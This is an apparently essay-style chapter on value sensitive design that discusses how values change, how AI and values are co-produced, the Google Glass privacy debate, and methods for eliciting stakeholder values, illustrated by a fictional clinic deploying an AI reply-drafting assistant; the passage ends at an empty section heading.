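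A hospital whose patients come from several cultures might use software to release test results. Interviews might show that some families expect to hear of a terminal illness before the patient does, and that other patients would regard this as a betrayal. The designer could not learn from the interviews whom the software should notify. She could have the hospital ask patients in advance who should receive bad news, so that those who prefer to could leave the matter to their families. A universalist could defend this as respect for autonomy, and a relativist could defend it as respect for each patient's own culture. But the hospital would still be asking the patient first, and a family that considers the question itself cruel would not accept this as neutral, so the designer would need to be able to justify asking the patient.

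## How values change over time and which changes should count

A hospital's software may release test results in a way that patients accept now but object to ten years later, even though the software has not changed. In *Design for value change* (2018), Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, observed that writers on VSD had paid little attention to this possibility and proposed a taxonomy of the ways values change. Much of the later work on the subject comes from a European research project based at Delft.

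### Five kinds of value change

The current version of the taxonomy, which van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023) set out in *Value Change and Technological Design*, has five kinds of change:

- A new value emerges. The engineers who built most of today's energy systems did not design for sustainability, which has since become a central value in the field.
- An existing value becomes relevant to a technology. People cared about health long before they built wind turbines. It became a consideration in turbine design only after researchers found that the noise could disturb neighbours and affect their mental health.
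- Priorities shift. Car designers originally concentrated on protecting the people inside the car and later gave more weight to pedestrians and cyclists.
- The meaning of a value shifts. People used to think of privacy mostly in terms of space, such as having a room of one's own. Now they commonly think of it in terms of information.
- A specification shifts. A specification translates a value into norms and design requirements for one technology in one setting. Until 2012, European law let farmers keep a hen in a bare cage with 550 square centimetres of floor. Since then a caged hen has had to have at least 750, with a nest, a perch and litter. A farmer had to rebuild even if the public cared about hens exactly as much as before and meant the same thing by their welfare.

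These kinds of change aren't sharply separated. Van der Weij and colleagues note that the car example also fits the last kind, if one says that designers now specify "safety" to include people outside the car. Sustainability isn't wholly new, since the term dates from 1713, when it referred to replanting German forests. In Schwartz's theory no value can be new, because the ten basic values are fixed and only their ranking can change. How a change is classified depends on how abstractly one describes the value, as in the dispute over universal values.

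The taxonomy is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a way of sorting cases. A company that asks its users every year how important privacy is to them might get the same answer each time, even if what they mean by "privacy" changes.

Value change also differs from value conflict. Two values conflict when a design cannot fully satisfy both at once, as when a heavier car protects its occupants better but uses more fuel. Such a conflict can last for decades without anyone's values changing. If people come to care more about sustainability, the conflict remains, but a compromise they used to accept may no longer be good enough. A system can also run into trouble without any change in values if its owners move it to a setting where people's values differ from those of its first users.

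### Why values change

Van der Weij and colleagues give three causes of value change. People can learn from new information that a technology affects something they already cared about, as with turbine noise. They can also learn from new experience what living with a device is like. Finally, new moral problems may require values that people did not need before.

Van de Poel and Kudina (2022), in *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change*, follow the American pragmatist John Dewey in building their theory around moral problems. Dewey treated values as tools for dealing with situations and thought people should revise them when they work badly. Van de Poel and Kudina define values as "evaluative devices that carry over from earlier experiences", which a society shares to some extent.

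In Dewey's account, inquiry begins with an "indeterminate situation", in which people feel that something is wrong but cannot yet say what. They react immediately, and they also try out general values from past situations as hypotheses. If their reaction conflicts with those values, they have to work out what the problem is and what to do about it. They then act on their answer, and if the unease persists they try again.

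Van de Poel and Kudina illustrate this with Jane, who is very hungry and has four slices of bread. She would like to eat them all, but she also believes in sharing with her brother Bob. She concludes that she may take three, because she is hungrier than Bob and would be content with one slice in his place. Van de Poel and Kudina call this reinterpretation of fairness for a single lunch value dynamism. If many people in many situations reached the same conclusion, a society might start to understand fairness as distribution according to need. This lasting change would be value adaptation. In a society with no idea of sharing, repeated quarrels over food might lead people to invent it, which would be value emergence. The older understanding need not disappear in any of these cases. Some people may still think fairness means equal shares, or the same person may use both ideas on different occasions.

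Van de Poel and Kudina's main example of adaptation is the "right to be forgotten". The early internet made it easy to keep everything forever, and people began to suffer for it. One lost a teaching position because of an old Facebook photo that showed alcohol. In 2014 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled for a Spanish man, Mario Costeja González, who wanted Google to stop linking his name to old newspaper notices about his debts. But Britain had allowed people to leave some old convictions behind since 1974, so they concede that one could also describe the case as the reinterpretation of an existing balance, or even as the emergence of a new value.

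In a summary of the same work, van de Poel gives explainability as an example from AI. Machine learning produces models whose reasoning even their developers often cannot follow, and people responded by articulating explainability as a value. If a bank uses such a model to refuse a loan, the decision may be accurate and the bank may accept responsibility for it, but the applicant still does not learn why she was refused, so accuracy and accountability do not fully cover her concern. Van de Poel rightly calls explainability only "somewhat" new. Citizens expected officials to give reasons long before computers existed, and in the 1970s researchers were already building medical programs that could explain their advice. Machine learning added a large number of decisions that nobody could explain.

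In this theory, technology triggers value change but does not directly cause it, because people must interpret the new situation. *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, a taxonomy from 2023, lists three areas in which technology affects morality: how people make decisions, relate to each other and perceive situations. The contraceptive pill, which is often credited with the sexual revolution, mainly affected decisions. *Understanding value change* (Van de Poel, 2022) looks at how the pill did so in the Netherlands, where it arrived in the early 1960s.

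Condoms had been available for centuries, so access to contraception cannot fully explain the change in sexual norms. Many Dutch people had begun to hold more liberal views before the pill arrived, although the public norm was still conservative. Family doctors had been reluctant to prescribe contraceptives because the existing ones often failed and the doctors did not want to contribute to abortions. The pill was reliable enough to remove that worry. Women could also take it for medical reasons, which made it less embarrassing to ask for. By 1976, 40% of Dutch women were using it. On this account, the pill made it easier for people to act on values many already held, and as more people did so, the public norm gave way.

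Public norms can differ from people's private values for a long time. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri describes groups in which everyone follows a norm that most members privately reject, because each believes that the others support it. She cites female genital cutting in countries such as Sudan and Burkina Faso, where surveys find much less support for the practice than its frequency would suggest. When such a norm collapses, observers may think that values have changed suddenly, even though people have only discovered that others reject the norm too.

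### AI and values produced together

In *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio (2024) object to the way many writers connect AI with values, arguing that nobody can embed a value in code. Code consists of instructions to a machine, and people attribute values to an AI system because of what happens when it operates among them. Technology and society shape each other in this process, which scholars call co-production.

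Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker placed a gender-neutral advertisement for jobs in science and engineering on a social network, and fewer women than men saw it. The network auctioned its advertising space, and other advertisers bid heavily to reach young women, so showing the job advertisement to women cost more. The bias came from the code together with the advertisers' bids, so a programmer who examined the code would have found a method for keeping costs down and no preference for men.

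Microsoft shut down Tay, a chatbot that learned from Twitter users, in less than a day after internet trolls taught it to write racist messages. Johnson and Verdicchio say that racism in society shaped Tay and that Tay in turn extended the meaning of "racism", because people now applied the word to a machine's output.

Johnson and Verdicchio partly aim their criticism at van de Poel, who distinguishes the values designers embed in a system from those it realises in use. They ask what would happen to the value of defending Israeli lives, supposedly embedded in the Iron Dome missile-defence system, if Hamas found a tactic that defeated it. The code would be the same, but the system would no longer protect people. Van de Poel could answer that the system would still embody the value but fail to realise it. This reply seems fair, but it does not resolve their practical point, because inspecting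 what the designers intended and built would not have uncovered the problem with the job advertisement. VSD's founders had also denied that designers permanently build values into a device, so the criticism applies more to the later vocabulary of "embedding" than to the founders' method.

On the co-production view, a system can come into conflict with people's values even when those values stay the same. If advertisers had started bidding more for women's attention halfway through the year, for example, people might have begun to complain of bias even though neither the code nor anyone's view of fairness had changed. A team that receives new complaints should therefore find out whether people's values have changed or the system has begun to affect them differently.

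### Google Glass

In 2013 Google began selling an early version of Glass, spectacles with a camera and a small display, to selected buyers. Google took care to protect wearers' privacy and promised them control of their data. But people around them could not tell whether they were being recorded. Some called the device "the end of privacy as we know it", and people became suspicious of wearers on dates, in cinemas and in gym locker rooms.

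In *Ethics from Within*, Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek (2019) examined online discussions of Google Glass to see how people were redefining privacy. They wanted a way around the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology is easy to change when it is new, but its effects become clear only once it is hard to change. Value change makes the dilemma worse because the technology may also alter the standards by which people will later judge it. They thought that scenarios about future morality were too speculative, while social experiments with technology involved no anticipation at all. They proposed studying how people talk about a device while it is still new, and claimed only a modest ability to anticipate what would follow.

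People in the discussions raised several ideas of privacy that Google's promise did not cover. They wanted strangers in public to politely avoid watching each other, some control over how they appeared to others, and ordinary moments to be forgotten. People could also feel uncomfortable at dinner with someone wearing Glass even when it was not recording. VSD's list of values defines privacy as control of information. That definition could not explain the discomfort, because a camera that is switched off does not threaten control of information.

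Van de Poel and Kudina classify the case as mainly value dynamism, because people reinterpreted privacy for one device. They would have called it adaptation if the new understandings had spread to other technologies.

The study shows what people could mean by privacy, but it is weaker evidence that the meaning changed. People who comment online choose to do so, and many of them had probably never met anyone wearing the device. The study also did not compare their views with those they held before Glass existed. At least one of the ideas was old, since the sociologist Erving Goffman described in 1963 how strangers avoid staring at each other, which he called "civil inattention". Glass may have prompted people to put into words an expectation they had always relied on. A designer has to account for the expectation either way, but it would be a mistake to count every newly expressed value as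 a new value.

*Glass Half Empty*, an essay in the *UCLA Law Review*, argues that some of the resistance to Google Glass came from a preference for the status quo and a dislike of new technology. Writing, cameras and smartphones must also have looked like a threat to forgetting when they were new, and the essay suggests that forgiveness can adapt. It concludes that privacy law should lag behind technology. Google stopped selling Glass to consumers in January 2015, so nobody found out whether bystanders would have grown used to it. Meta has since sold millions of camera glasses, which have a small light that shows when they are recording. Those sales show that many people want to wear such glasses, but not how bystanders feel about them.

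### How fast values move

Scholars disagree about how fast values change partly because they measure different things. Hofstede thought a culture's values take 50 to 100 years to change unless something extreme happens, although later studies have found faster change using his measures. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that people form their values before adulthood and change them little afterwards. In his view, a society's values change mainly because younger generations replace older ones.

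Inglehart asked survey respondents to choose between "materialist" goals, such as order and stable prices, and "postmaterialist" ones, such as free speech and a greater say in government. In the early 1970s, materialists outnumbered postmaterialists by about four to one in the six Western European countries he studied. By 2000, the two groups were about the same size. This large change took 30 years, and each generation mostly kept its position relative to the others.

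Studies that question the same people repeatedly mostly find that their views are stable. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020) analyzed 183 General Social Survey questions that the same US adults answered up to three times between 2006 and 2014. Most of the changes in their answers looked like temporary shifts or measurement error. Lasting change was somewhat more likely among young people and on prominent public issues. Many of the questions were about attitudes, which are presumably less stable than basic values.

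Major life changes can affect values more. Anat Bardi and colleagues followed police recruits, psychology and business students, and Polish migrants to Britain. In all three groups, people's values already suited their new circumstances near the beginning, which suggests that people choose careers and countries partly to fit their values. The migrants, whose lives had changed most, showed the clearest evidence of adjusting their values afterwards. Technology may sometimes change values too. Nina Hansen and colleagues linked Ethiopian children's laptop use to greater support for gender equality.

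Crises also change people's values, at least for a while. Florencia Sortheix and colleagues compared surveys of people aged 16 to 35 in 16 European countries between 2002 and 2014. After the financial crisis, young people placed more importance on security, tradition and benevolence, and less on pleasure, stimulation and independence. Power became more important to them in countries that spent little on welfare and less important in those that spent a lot. But each survey used a new sample, so the study cannot show how many individuals' values changed.

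Van de Poel and Kudina cite research which found that health and safety gained importance relative to privacy, democracy and economic welfare during the first phase of the COVID-19 pandemic, and that this shift later partly reversed. A designer who permanently relaxed a system's privacy protections in spring 2020 would have been acting on priorities that did not fully last.

The broadest recent evidence shows that countries' values grew further apart overall between 1981 and 2022, while those of countries in the same region became more alike. It comes from *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024), which analysed World Values Survey answers from more than 400,000 people in 76 countries. The values that diverged most concerned children's obedience and whether homosexuality, euthanasia, divorce, prostitution, suicide and abortion can be justified. People in Europe, Oceania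 and the Americas became more permissive on these matters, while average views elsewhere were stable.

Growing wealth does not explain the difference by itself. According to *Are the world's cultures growing apart?* (2024), a summary of the study, wealth per person increased by similar amounts in Hong Kong and Canada between 2000 and 2020. But acceptance of homosexuality grew faster in Canada, and the belief that children should learn to work hard weakened there while strengthening in Hong Kong. A company that sells the same system in both places cannot assume that values in one will eventually match those in the other.

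National averages can also hide changes within a country. In the United States, voters' positions on political issues formed more widely separated clusters in 2024 than in 1988, and most of the separation happened between 2008 and 2020.

Judgments about a specific practice can change much faster than general priorities. Gallup found that 27% of Americans supported legal recognition of same-sex marriage in 1996 and 71% did in 2022. No survey of basic values shows a change of that size in so short a time. Many who changed their minds probably valued fairness and family all along and came to apply these values to more people. Most of the examples from technology are similar. The meaning of a value for a particular product usually changes during the product's life, and surveys of general values are poorly suited to detecting this change.

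### Which changes justify a redesign

When opinion changes, a company has practical reasons to respond, since its customers may leave or a new law may require it to act, as the ban on battery cages required farmers to. These reasons concern social acceptance and do not show that the new opinion is right. Jacobs and Huldtgren's objection to VSD, that what people value may differ from what they ought to value, also applies to changes in values. Van de Poel lists four possible verdicts on a change: it may be moral progress, moral regress or morally neutral, or people may not yet know enough to judge. He also holds that explaining a change mostly does not settle which verdict is right. Someone can accept his whole account of the pill in the Netherlands and still welcome or deplore the new sexual morality.

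Philosophers disagree about whether moral values themselves can change. Most realists, who think that what is good does not depend on anyone's opinion, would say that only our beliefs about it change. Those who explain values as desires can easily allow for change but have trouble explaining why any desire is better than another. Van de Poel suggests treating values as beliefs about what is good. On this view, a change should count if people have good grounds for the new belief, such as new evidence or experience. Designers can examine those grounds even while the philosophical dispute remains unsettled.

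Suppose a firm's employees objected five years ago to software that recorded their typing, but most of them now say they don't mind. The firm wants to remove the limits it placed on the software. It could ask at least four questions about the change in the employees' views.

The firm could ask whether the employees would keep their new opinion if they were better informed. If they do not know that managers use the recordings to decide whom to dismiss, their acceptance counts for little. The philosopher James Griffin similarly explained a person's good by what she would desire if she understood the things she desired. But information does not necessarily correct a selfish or cruel desire. A manager might know exactly how the recordings distress his staff and still want the recordings. Nobody is fully informed, so the firm would also have to guess what its employees would think if they were.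 Van de Poel adds that deciding which conditions are ideal for forming a desire already requires a value judgment.

A related proposal is to ask what people want to want. A smoker may wish he didn't crave cigarettes, and an employee who enjoys seeing her colleagues' rankings may wish she didn't care about them. This test excludes some impulses that people would disown, but it doesn't exclude a prejudice that someone is content to have. Graham Oddie has examined whether people who care about each other could arrive at shared desires by each taking account of what the others want, and found that they could under fairly mild conditions. However, if one member of the group cares only about himself, the others may end up adopting his desires.

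The firm could also ask whether the change came from wider experience. After five years with the software, employees may have found that it catches fraud and rarely embarrasses anyone, which would be a better basis for an opinion than their original fears. But Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have argued that people who live with deprivation often adapt by lowering their expectations until they no longer complain. Employees who have stopped objecting may have given up hope of anything better. John Stuart Mill proposed relying on people who know both alternatives, which here might be staff who have recently worked somewhere without monitoring. Such people are easy to find for office software, but when everybody uses a technology, it is almost impossible to find anyone who knows the alternative.

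A pragmatist would ask whether the new value solves a moral problem that the old ones did not. Sustainability does well by this standard. Economic growth, safety and efficiency did not address damage that was spreading across the planet, but sustainability gave people a way to identify the problem and act on it. The employees' new tolerance does less well, because it is not clear what problem it solves for them.

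The difficulty with this test is that people need values to decide what counts as a problem or a solution. Van de Poel and Kudina partly answer this by saying that people can feel uneasy about a situation before they apply any value to it, and that whether a solution works depends largely on the outside world. But unease can come from prejudice. Many white Americans in the mid-twentieth century were uneasy about having Black neighbours, and segregated housing relieved their unease but greatly harmed the people it kept out. So one has to ask who has the problem and whom the solution would harm, which is a question about justice.

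Finally, the firm could ask whether somebody manipulated the employees. They might have changed their minds after managers hinted that only dishonest people object to monitoring. Van der Weij and colleagues describe a similar danger on social media, where a negative emotional climate may lead people to care more about security and avoiding threats. If a platform tightened its rules in response, it would be treating an effect of its own product as independent evidence of what people want.

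The line between persuasion and manipulation is hard to draw, and nobody chooses the upbringing that gave them their values. Manipulation can also lead people to true beliefs, as when an animal welfare campaign uses misleading photographs to convince people of something correct about factory farms. Evidence of manipulation is therefore a reason to give the new opinion less weight, but the old opinion still has to be justified separately.

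Since no single test is sufficient, it is best to treat the answers as evidence of differing strength. There is fairly good reason to count the bystanders' objections to Glass. Google had strong reason to encourage the opposite opinion, and a camera that people cannot tell is recording creates a real problem for them. It is less clear how many bystanders had experienced what they objected to, or whether longer experience would have changed their minds. There is little reason to count the change among the employees unless the firm can show that they understood how it used the recordings and felt free to object.

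The firm can reasonably demand more evidence before it removes a protection than before it adds one. If it limits the recordings and later finds that nobody minded them, it can lift the limits, but if lifting them proves to be a mistake, it cannot make its managers forget what they have read. This asymmetry does not hold everywhere, since a hospital that restricts access to records to protect privacy may delay treatment that someone needs. Van de Poel also leaves open whether ethical experts should make these judgments or the people affected should, through some democratic process. In the example, the firm that wants the recordings also judges whether its employees' opinion is good enough to act on.

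## Finding out which values matter in a particular setting

A firm can't judge whether people's values have changed until it knows what those values are. VSD has no fixed sequence for finding out. A practical order is to describe the setting, list the people the system affects, decide where to end the list, choose a way of learning what those people value, and compare what they say with what they do.

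The following example shows what the steps involve. A health clinic that receives several hundred messages a week from patients plans to introduce an AI assistant that drafts a reply to each one, which staff can edit before sending. A secondary school will later adopt the same assistant for messages from parents and pupils. The clinic, the school and the designer's findings about them are fictional.

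### Describing the setting

A designer needs to know what people do in a setting, what roles they have, which customs they follow and what the activity is for. Designers can easily overlook the purpose because everyone present takes it for granted. Privacy researchers Adam Barth, Helen Nissenbaum and colleagues imagined an onlooker from another planet watching a hospital. Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026) expand the example in *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*. A visiting doctor, a passer-by at the window and an alien from a planet without sickness all see the same events, but the alien can't make sense of them because it doesn't know that hospitals exist to relieve illness.

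The clinic's designer spends a week beside the front desk. Most messages concern appointments, prescriptions and test results, and some come from people writing on behalf of an elderly parent. Receptionists answer the routine messages and pass the rest to a nurse, who phones when the news is bad. Nobody has written down this custom, so a designer who had read only the clinic's procedures might have built an assistant that sends bad news by email.

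The designer also has to record what the project is meant to achieve. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, ask designers to be open about the values a project is meant to support and about their own. The developers of UrbanSim, a program that simulates the growth of cities, did this early. As Friedman and colleagues describe it, they committed to fairness, accountability and support for the democratic process. They treated other values, such as walkable neighbourhoods and room for businesses to expand, as ones that residents might not all share. The clinic's managers want to save staff time, and the designer records this as their aim so that nobody later mistakes it for something patients asked for.

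### Deciding who counts

The clinic's direct stakeholders are the receptionists, nurses and doctors who edit the drafts, and the patients who receive the replies. These patients read what the system produces, unlike those in the founders' medical-records example. The indirect stakeholders include relatives whose illnesses patients mention, patients who only telephone and may wait longer if staff are busy with messages, and the local pharmacist, who has to explain any unclear reply about a prescription.

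The list of stakeholders could also include taxpayers, the firm that supplies the language model and the people whose writing the firm used to train it. VSD researchers have noted that, in theory, every human being could be an indirect stakeholder. Ajmani and colleagues examine this problem with thought experiments, which they treat as a form of argument. They take a definition, imagine a case and work out what the definition implies for it.

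Ajmani and colleagues consider a program that predicts whether a convicted defendant will reoffend, for judges to use in sentencing. They take VSD to hold that designers should value a person's perspective if and only if she is a stakeholder, and that she is a stakeholder if and only if she interacts with the system or it affects her. On these premises, designers should consult judges, which seems right. But they should also value the perspective of a for-profit prison owner, because the owner earns more if the program overestimates the risk and courts lock up more people. Ajmani and colleagues expect most people to balk at this.

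Ajmani and colleagues argue that the definition can also leave out someone who ought to be heard. Legislators decide whether courts may use such a program, but the program may hardly affect them. Because one could reply that it affects them through their voters, the paper imagines a "divine alien legislator" whom the people of Earth have lawfully elected, but who lives light-years away and is indifferent to what happens here. Under VSD's definition, designers have no reason to consult this legislator, even about a policy the legislator has the authority to make.

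To remedy this, they borrow a test of legitimacy from management research, based on whether the system has a moral or contractual obligation to the person. They conclude that the prison owner fails the test and the legislator passes. They also consider adding critical race theory, which they say obliges designers to prioritise people from systematically marginalised groups. A designer could then explain why the views of a convicted person from a racial minority should count for more than the prison owner's.

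The prison owner is a problem for VSD only if everyone on the list is entitled to influence the design. Friedman and colleagues only ask designers to look widely for stakeholders, then give reasons for including the groups the system is likely to affect most and for not involving others. Listing the prison owner helps designers notice that somebody profits from one kind of error and may lobby for it. But Ajmani and colleagues are right that VSD gives no rule for deciding whose views to include. The advice to concentrate on the people most affected doesn't exclude the owner, whose income may depend heavily on the program.

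Being elected gives the alien authority over the program, but it is not clear that the program therefore owes the alien anything, so their legitimacy test seems to need a separate provision for people with authority. The test also requires the designer to make a moral judgment about who is owed what, which is much of what she wanted help with. Its advantage is that she has to state an obligation that other people can dispute.

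The clinic's designer keeps on her list everyone to whom the clinic has a duty, including patients who never write and relatives whose details appear in messages. She adds the health regulator because it has authority over the clinic. The supplier of the language model charges for each message, so she notes its interest in longer exchanges but does not ask what it values. She leaves out taxpayers, and records that the effect on each of them is tiny and that the regulator already represents the public. Before closing the list, she asks what the worst thing is that could happen to each group she has omitted, and then adds people who write to the clinic while suicidal. They send very few messages, but a bad reply could harm them more than it could harm anyone else.

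### Asking different groups the same questions

The study of an office screen showing a plaza is a good model for comparing stakeholders, because the researchers planned the work with both groups together. For the people in the office, Friedman and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment with three conditions: a real window, a plasma screen showing the same view in real time, and a covered window. The researchers recorded heart rate, skin conductance, eye movements and performance on creative and other mental tasks, then interviewed each participant for 50 minutes. In the early results, participants' heart rates recovered from mild stress faster with the real window than with the covered one. The screen sometimes worked more like the real window and sometimes more like the covered one.

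The researchers asked people in the plaza some of the same questions and found that the watchers were less worried than the people they watched. In the plaza survey, women were more concerned than men, regardless of whether one person, thousands or millions would see the images.

By varying the distance and the size of the audience, the researchers learned more than they would have from a general question about privacy. The survey suggests that women would have been more concerned than men even if a designer had limited the view to one nearby office. Friedman and colleagues do not report the size of the preliminary difference between the watchers and the people being watched. Part of that difference may exist because the watchers had experienced whatever benefit the screen offered, while the people outside were judging a device that did nothing for them. This unequal benefit is also the reason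 to ask both groups.

The clinic's designer can use the same approach by asking staff and patients how they would feel if software read a message before any person did. She can then vary who else could see the message and what it is about, from a change of appointment to a sexually transmitted infection.

### Starting from a list or from people's own accounts

Designers can ask people about values on a prepared list, such as the one VSD's founders published, or they can start with what people say about their own lives. Christopher Le Dantec, Erika Poole and Susan Wyche argued for the second approach in 2009. They thought a designer who started with a list would interpret whatever she found in terms of its values. They wanted empirical work to come earlier and used methods such as asking people to take photographs and talk about them.

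A list of values still has advantages. People rarely mention what they take for granted, and they may not think of those who are absent. A patient describing what she wants from the clinic may not mention her sister's privacy, even though her message describes her sister's cancer. Identifying values locally also tends to produce a mixture of moral concerns and ordinary preferences, as philosophical critics of VSD complained.

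Bednar and Spiekermann, in *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, tested whether ethical theories could help people discover values without a list. Their participants were 71 master's students in information systems. Of these, 24 analysed a fictional smart teddy bear, 12 a fictional app for bicycle couriers, and 35, mostly in pairs, a real telemedicine service. After lectures on three ethical theories, they answered a question based on each:

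- Utilitarianism: what consequences could widespread use have for direct and indirect stakeholders?
- Virtue ethics, which judges people by their character: what virtues or vices could widespread use produce in them?
- Deontology: which of your own principles that you would want to be a universal law would the technology support or harm?

The students produced 1,471 ideas, of which 1,264 concerned values or virtues. The utilitarian question yielded 583 of these, the question about virtues 386 and the question about principles 295. Each question yielded between 74 and 79 different values, but the kinds of values differed. The question about virtues produced 44 of the 47 virtues in the study, including courage, which came up in the worry that a child with a constant digital companion might become less courageous. The question about principles produced the largest share of values that are good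 in themselves, such as equality and freedom.

The students answered the question about principles last, so they might have run out of ideas. In a pilot study, that question came second and still produced the fewest ideas, which makes this explanation less likely. But the main study had no comparison group. Nobody worked from a list or spent the same time thinking without a theory, so the results can't show how much the theories contributed.

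Bednar and Spiekermann then compared the students' values with 11 themes that recur in 84 published documents on AI ethics. The students had found all 11 for every product, with two exceptions. Nobody analysing the telemedicine service raised environmental sustainability, and none of the 24 people analysing the bear, a talking toy for small children, raised transparency. The students also found many values outside the 11 themes. Bednar and Spiekermann take this as an argument against lists, but checking a list would have revealed both omissions. It therefore makes sense to collect values locally and then consult a list to look for gaps.

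The theories did not stop the students from relying on fashionable ideas either. They constantly raised privacy, and about half their ideas concerned the good of individuals, while only about a tenth concerned purely social values. The students were also imagining what couriers, parents and patients would care about, so an exercise like this can prepare a designer for interviews but can't replace them.

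### Interviews, diaries and surveys about AI

People often find it hard to name their values in the abstract, so designers have developed ways to make the subject concrete. The 14 methods surveyed by Friedman and colleagues include interviews, sketches, short fictional scenarios, mock-ups and field observation.

Kwon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) combined several such methods in *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer*. They asked eight South Koreans to keep a diary of their prayers for two weeks, and interviewed them before and afterwards. In each diary entry, participants described where they were, what they prayed for, how they felt and what an imaginary magical tool would do to help. The researchers identified four values: self-reflection, serenity, community and authenticity, which here meant honesty in prayer and a genuine connection with God.

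Serenity is close to the "calmness" on VSD's list, but the list has no obvious equivalent for authenticity, which was the most important of the four. Participants also experienced community in different ways. Some felt strengthened by praying together, while one who sometimes cried in church said she couldn't pray deeply if someone might see her. A survey asking them to rate community from 1 to 5 would not have shown this difference.

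Kwon and colleagues turned the findings into four imaginary AI services and discussed them with 21 Korean Christians, five of whom had kept diaries. One diarist had disliked a prayer that ChatGPT wrote for him because it left him nothing to think through, but he liked a Bible app that asked him questions. The researchers therefore designed a service that asks questions about the user's prayer. Only nine of the 21 said they would use it, the fewest for any of the four. One woman compared it to an interview with a very analytical person who kept probing. The specific things one person values may not suit another, even when both share a religion and live in the same country.

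Surveys reach more people and can show how priorities vary with the task. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) studied system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a language model, which take precedence over a user's requests. They collected 1,309 prompts and sorted their contents into seven topics, including the AI's role, communication style and safety rules. They then surveyed 109 people, nearly all of whom used AI at least weekly. Participants rated how important 13 values from VSD were for system prompts in general. For three randomly assigned topics, they also saw real examples and chose up to five values that mattered most.

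Privacy had the highest average in the general ratings, at 4.72 out of 5, followed by freedom from bias and human welfare. When participants chose values by topic, they chose freedom from bias more often than privacy on average. More than 80% chose freedom from bias for instructions about the quality of responses. Many chose courtesy and calmness for instructions about communication style, but few did for other topics. About 40% chose identity and autonomy for instructions about the AI's role. Designers who had used only the general ratings might have dropped courtesy.

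The survey covered only the values the researchers had listed, so it cannot show whether people care about something else. All the respondents were also users. Environmental sustainability came last overall and by topic, but people who live beside data centres might have ranked it differently.

Interviews with several groups in one community can show which values they share. In 2020, C. Estelle Smith and colleagues studied ORES, a machine-learning system that predicts the quality of Wikipedia edits and supplies those predictions to many of the tools editors use. They found that different stakeholder groups largely agreed that ORES should reduce the work of maintaining the encyclopedia, leave the final judgment to people, support different ways of working, encourage positive engagement with diverse editors, and help establish trust in both people and algorithms.

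"Leave the final judgment to people" gives a developer more guidance than "autonomy" because it comes from people who know what the tool is for. But interviews with a community's current members miss the people who have already left. In 2013, Aaron Halfaker and colleagues found that Wikipedia's semi-automated tools for fighting vandalism also led to the rejection of many well-meaning newcomers' edits, and that newcomers treated this way were less likely to stay.

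### Deriving values from text

Interviews are slow, and a public consultation may produce thousands of written comments that nobody has time to read. In 2021, Enrico Liscio and colleagues developed Axies, a method for identifying the values that matter in a particular setting from such comments. People interpret the comments, and software helps them choose which ones to read.

Each annotator first works alone. The software represents the meaning of every comment as a set of numbers and keeps selecting comments that differ from those the annotator has already seen, so a few dozen can cover a wide range of opinion. The annotator decides which value underlies each comment and gives that value a name and some keywords. The annotators then meet to merge their lists and agree on what each value means.

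Liscio and colleagues tried Axies on comments from two Dutch consultations, one on relaxing COVID-19 measures and one on sustainable energy. Six annotators produced the lists of values. Two policy experts and 72 crowd workers then evaluated the lists and compared them with Schwartz's ten basic values. The new lists were more specific to their subjects than Schwartz's values, consistent across annotators, and understandable to ordinary readers.

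The agreement between annotators is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the commenters would recognise the values attributed to them. The comments also came only from people who chose to take part. The clinic's old messages would be a convenient source, but they contain nothing from patients who never write. The designer would also need permission to use them, since patients wrote them to get medical help.

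Other researchers have tried to automate the interpretation too, using value inference, which estimates people's values from what they say, choose or do. In a competition that Johannes Kiesel and colleagues organised in 2023, teams built programs to identify which of 20 kinds of value lay behind short arguments. The winning entry, which combined several language models, still made many errors. It scored 0.56 out of 1, the score a program would get if, for example, 56% of the labels it assigned were correct and it found 56% of the correct labels.

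Newer models may do better, but some of the difficulty is in the task itself. Human annotators often disagree about which value an argument expresses, so the right answer is not always clear. People also choose arguments to suit their audience. A patient who wants a quick appointment may write about safety because she expects the clinic to respond to it. The competition also used a fixed set of values, so even a perfect program would have missed any value outside that set. Programs of this kind could help the clinic's designer find messages worth reading, but she should not treat their output as a report of what patients value.

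### Comparing words with behaviour

People do not always act on the values they express. Most of the diarists in the study by Kwon and colleagues were reluctant to use technology in their prayers, but they used Bible apps and had prayed together over video calls. One recalled that remote worship had been considered heresy before the pandemic.

Participants may have been sincere in their reluctance to use technology, even though they used it. Kwon and colleagues think they were continually negotiating how much technology they could use before it spoiled the experience. A person may look up a verse on a phone and still not want a machine to write their confession. People may also use technology because they have no alternative, as when a church closes its doors and offers only a video call. A mismatch between what people say and what they do gives the designer a reason to ask them about the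 particular occasion.

Neumann and colleagues found that 89% of survey participants wanted to see something of the system prompts, at least in certain situations, but the survey did not measure how many would read them. VSD's early work on cookies suggests that some might not, since people who wanted websites to ask for consent could still start clicking without reading.

Liscio and colleagues tried to infer people's values by comparing their policy choices in a consultation on energy with the reasons they gave. Accounting for cases where the two did not match improved the estimates of each person's priorities. The researchers also tested a strategy for choosing whom to question further, but it did not do much better than similar methods.

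For the clinic, the designer interviews 12 members of staff and 25 patients, including eight who normally telephone. She then runs a two-week trial in which the assistant drafts replies for staff to edit and send. The receptionists told her beforehand that they would read every draft carefully, but during the Monday morning rush they send some within three seconds of opening them. When she asks about this, they say they trusted the drafts about appointments and had not noticed that a few of those messages also mentioned symptoms.

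At the end of this step, her notes include these four findings:

| What people want | Who raised it | What they mean by it | What happened in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A prompt reply | Patients and receptionists | An answer on the same day | Patients who had heard nothing by the next morning telephoned |
| Attention from a person | Patients with sensitive problems | Someone at the clinic has read the message | Staff sent some drafts almost unread when busy |
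| Confidentiality | Patients and relatives | Nobody else at home sees the reply | Several couples shared an email address |
| Room for judgment | Nurses | Freedom to telephone instead of writing | Nurses discarded drafts about bad results and telephoned |

The order of the rows has no significance. The designer has not yet decided which of these should matter more when they conflict.

### Signs that something has gone wrong

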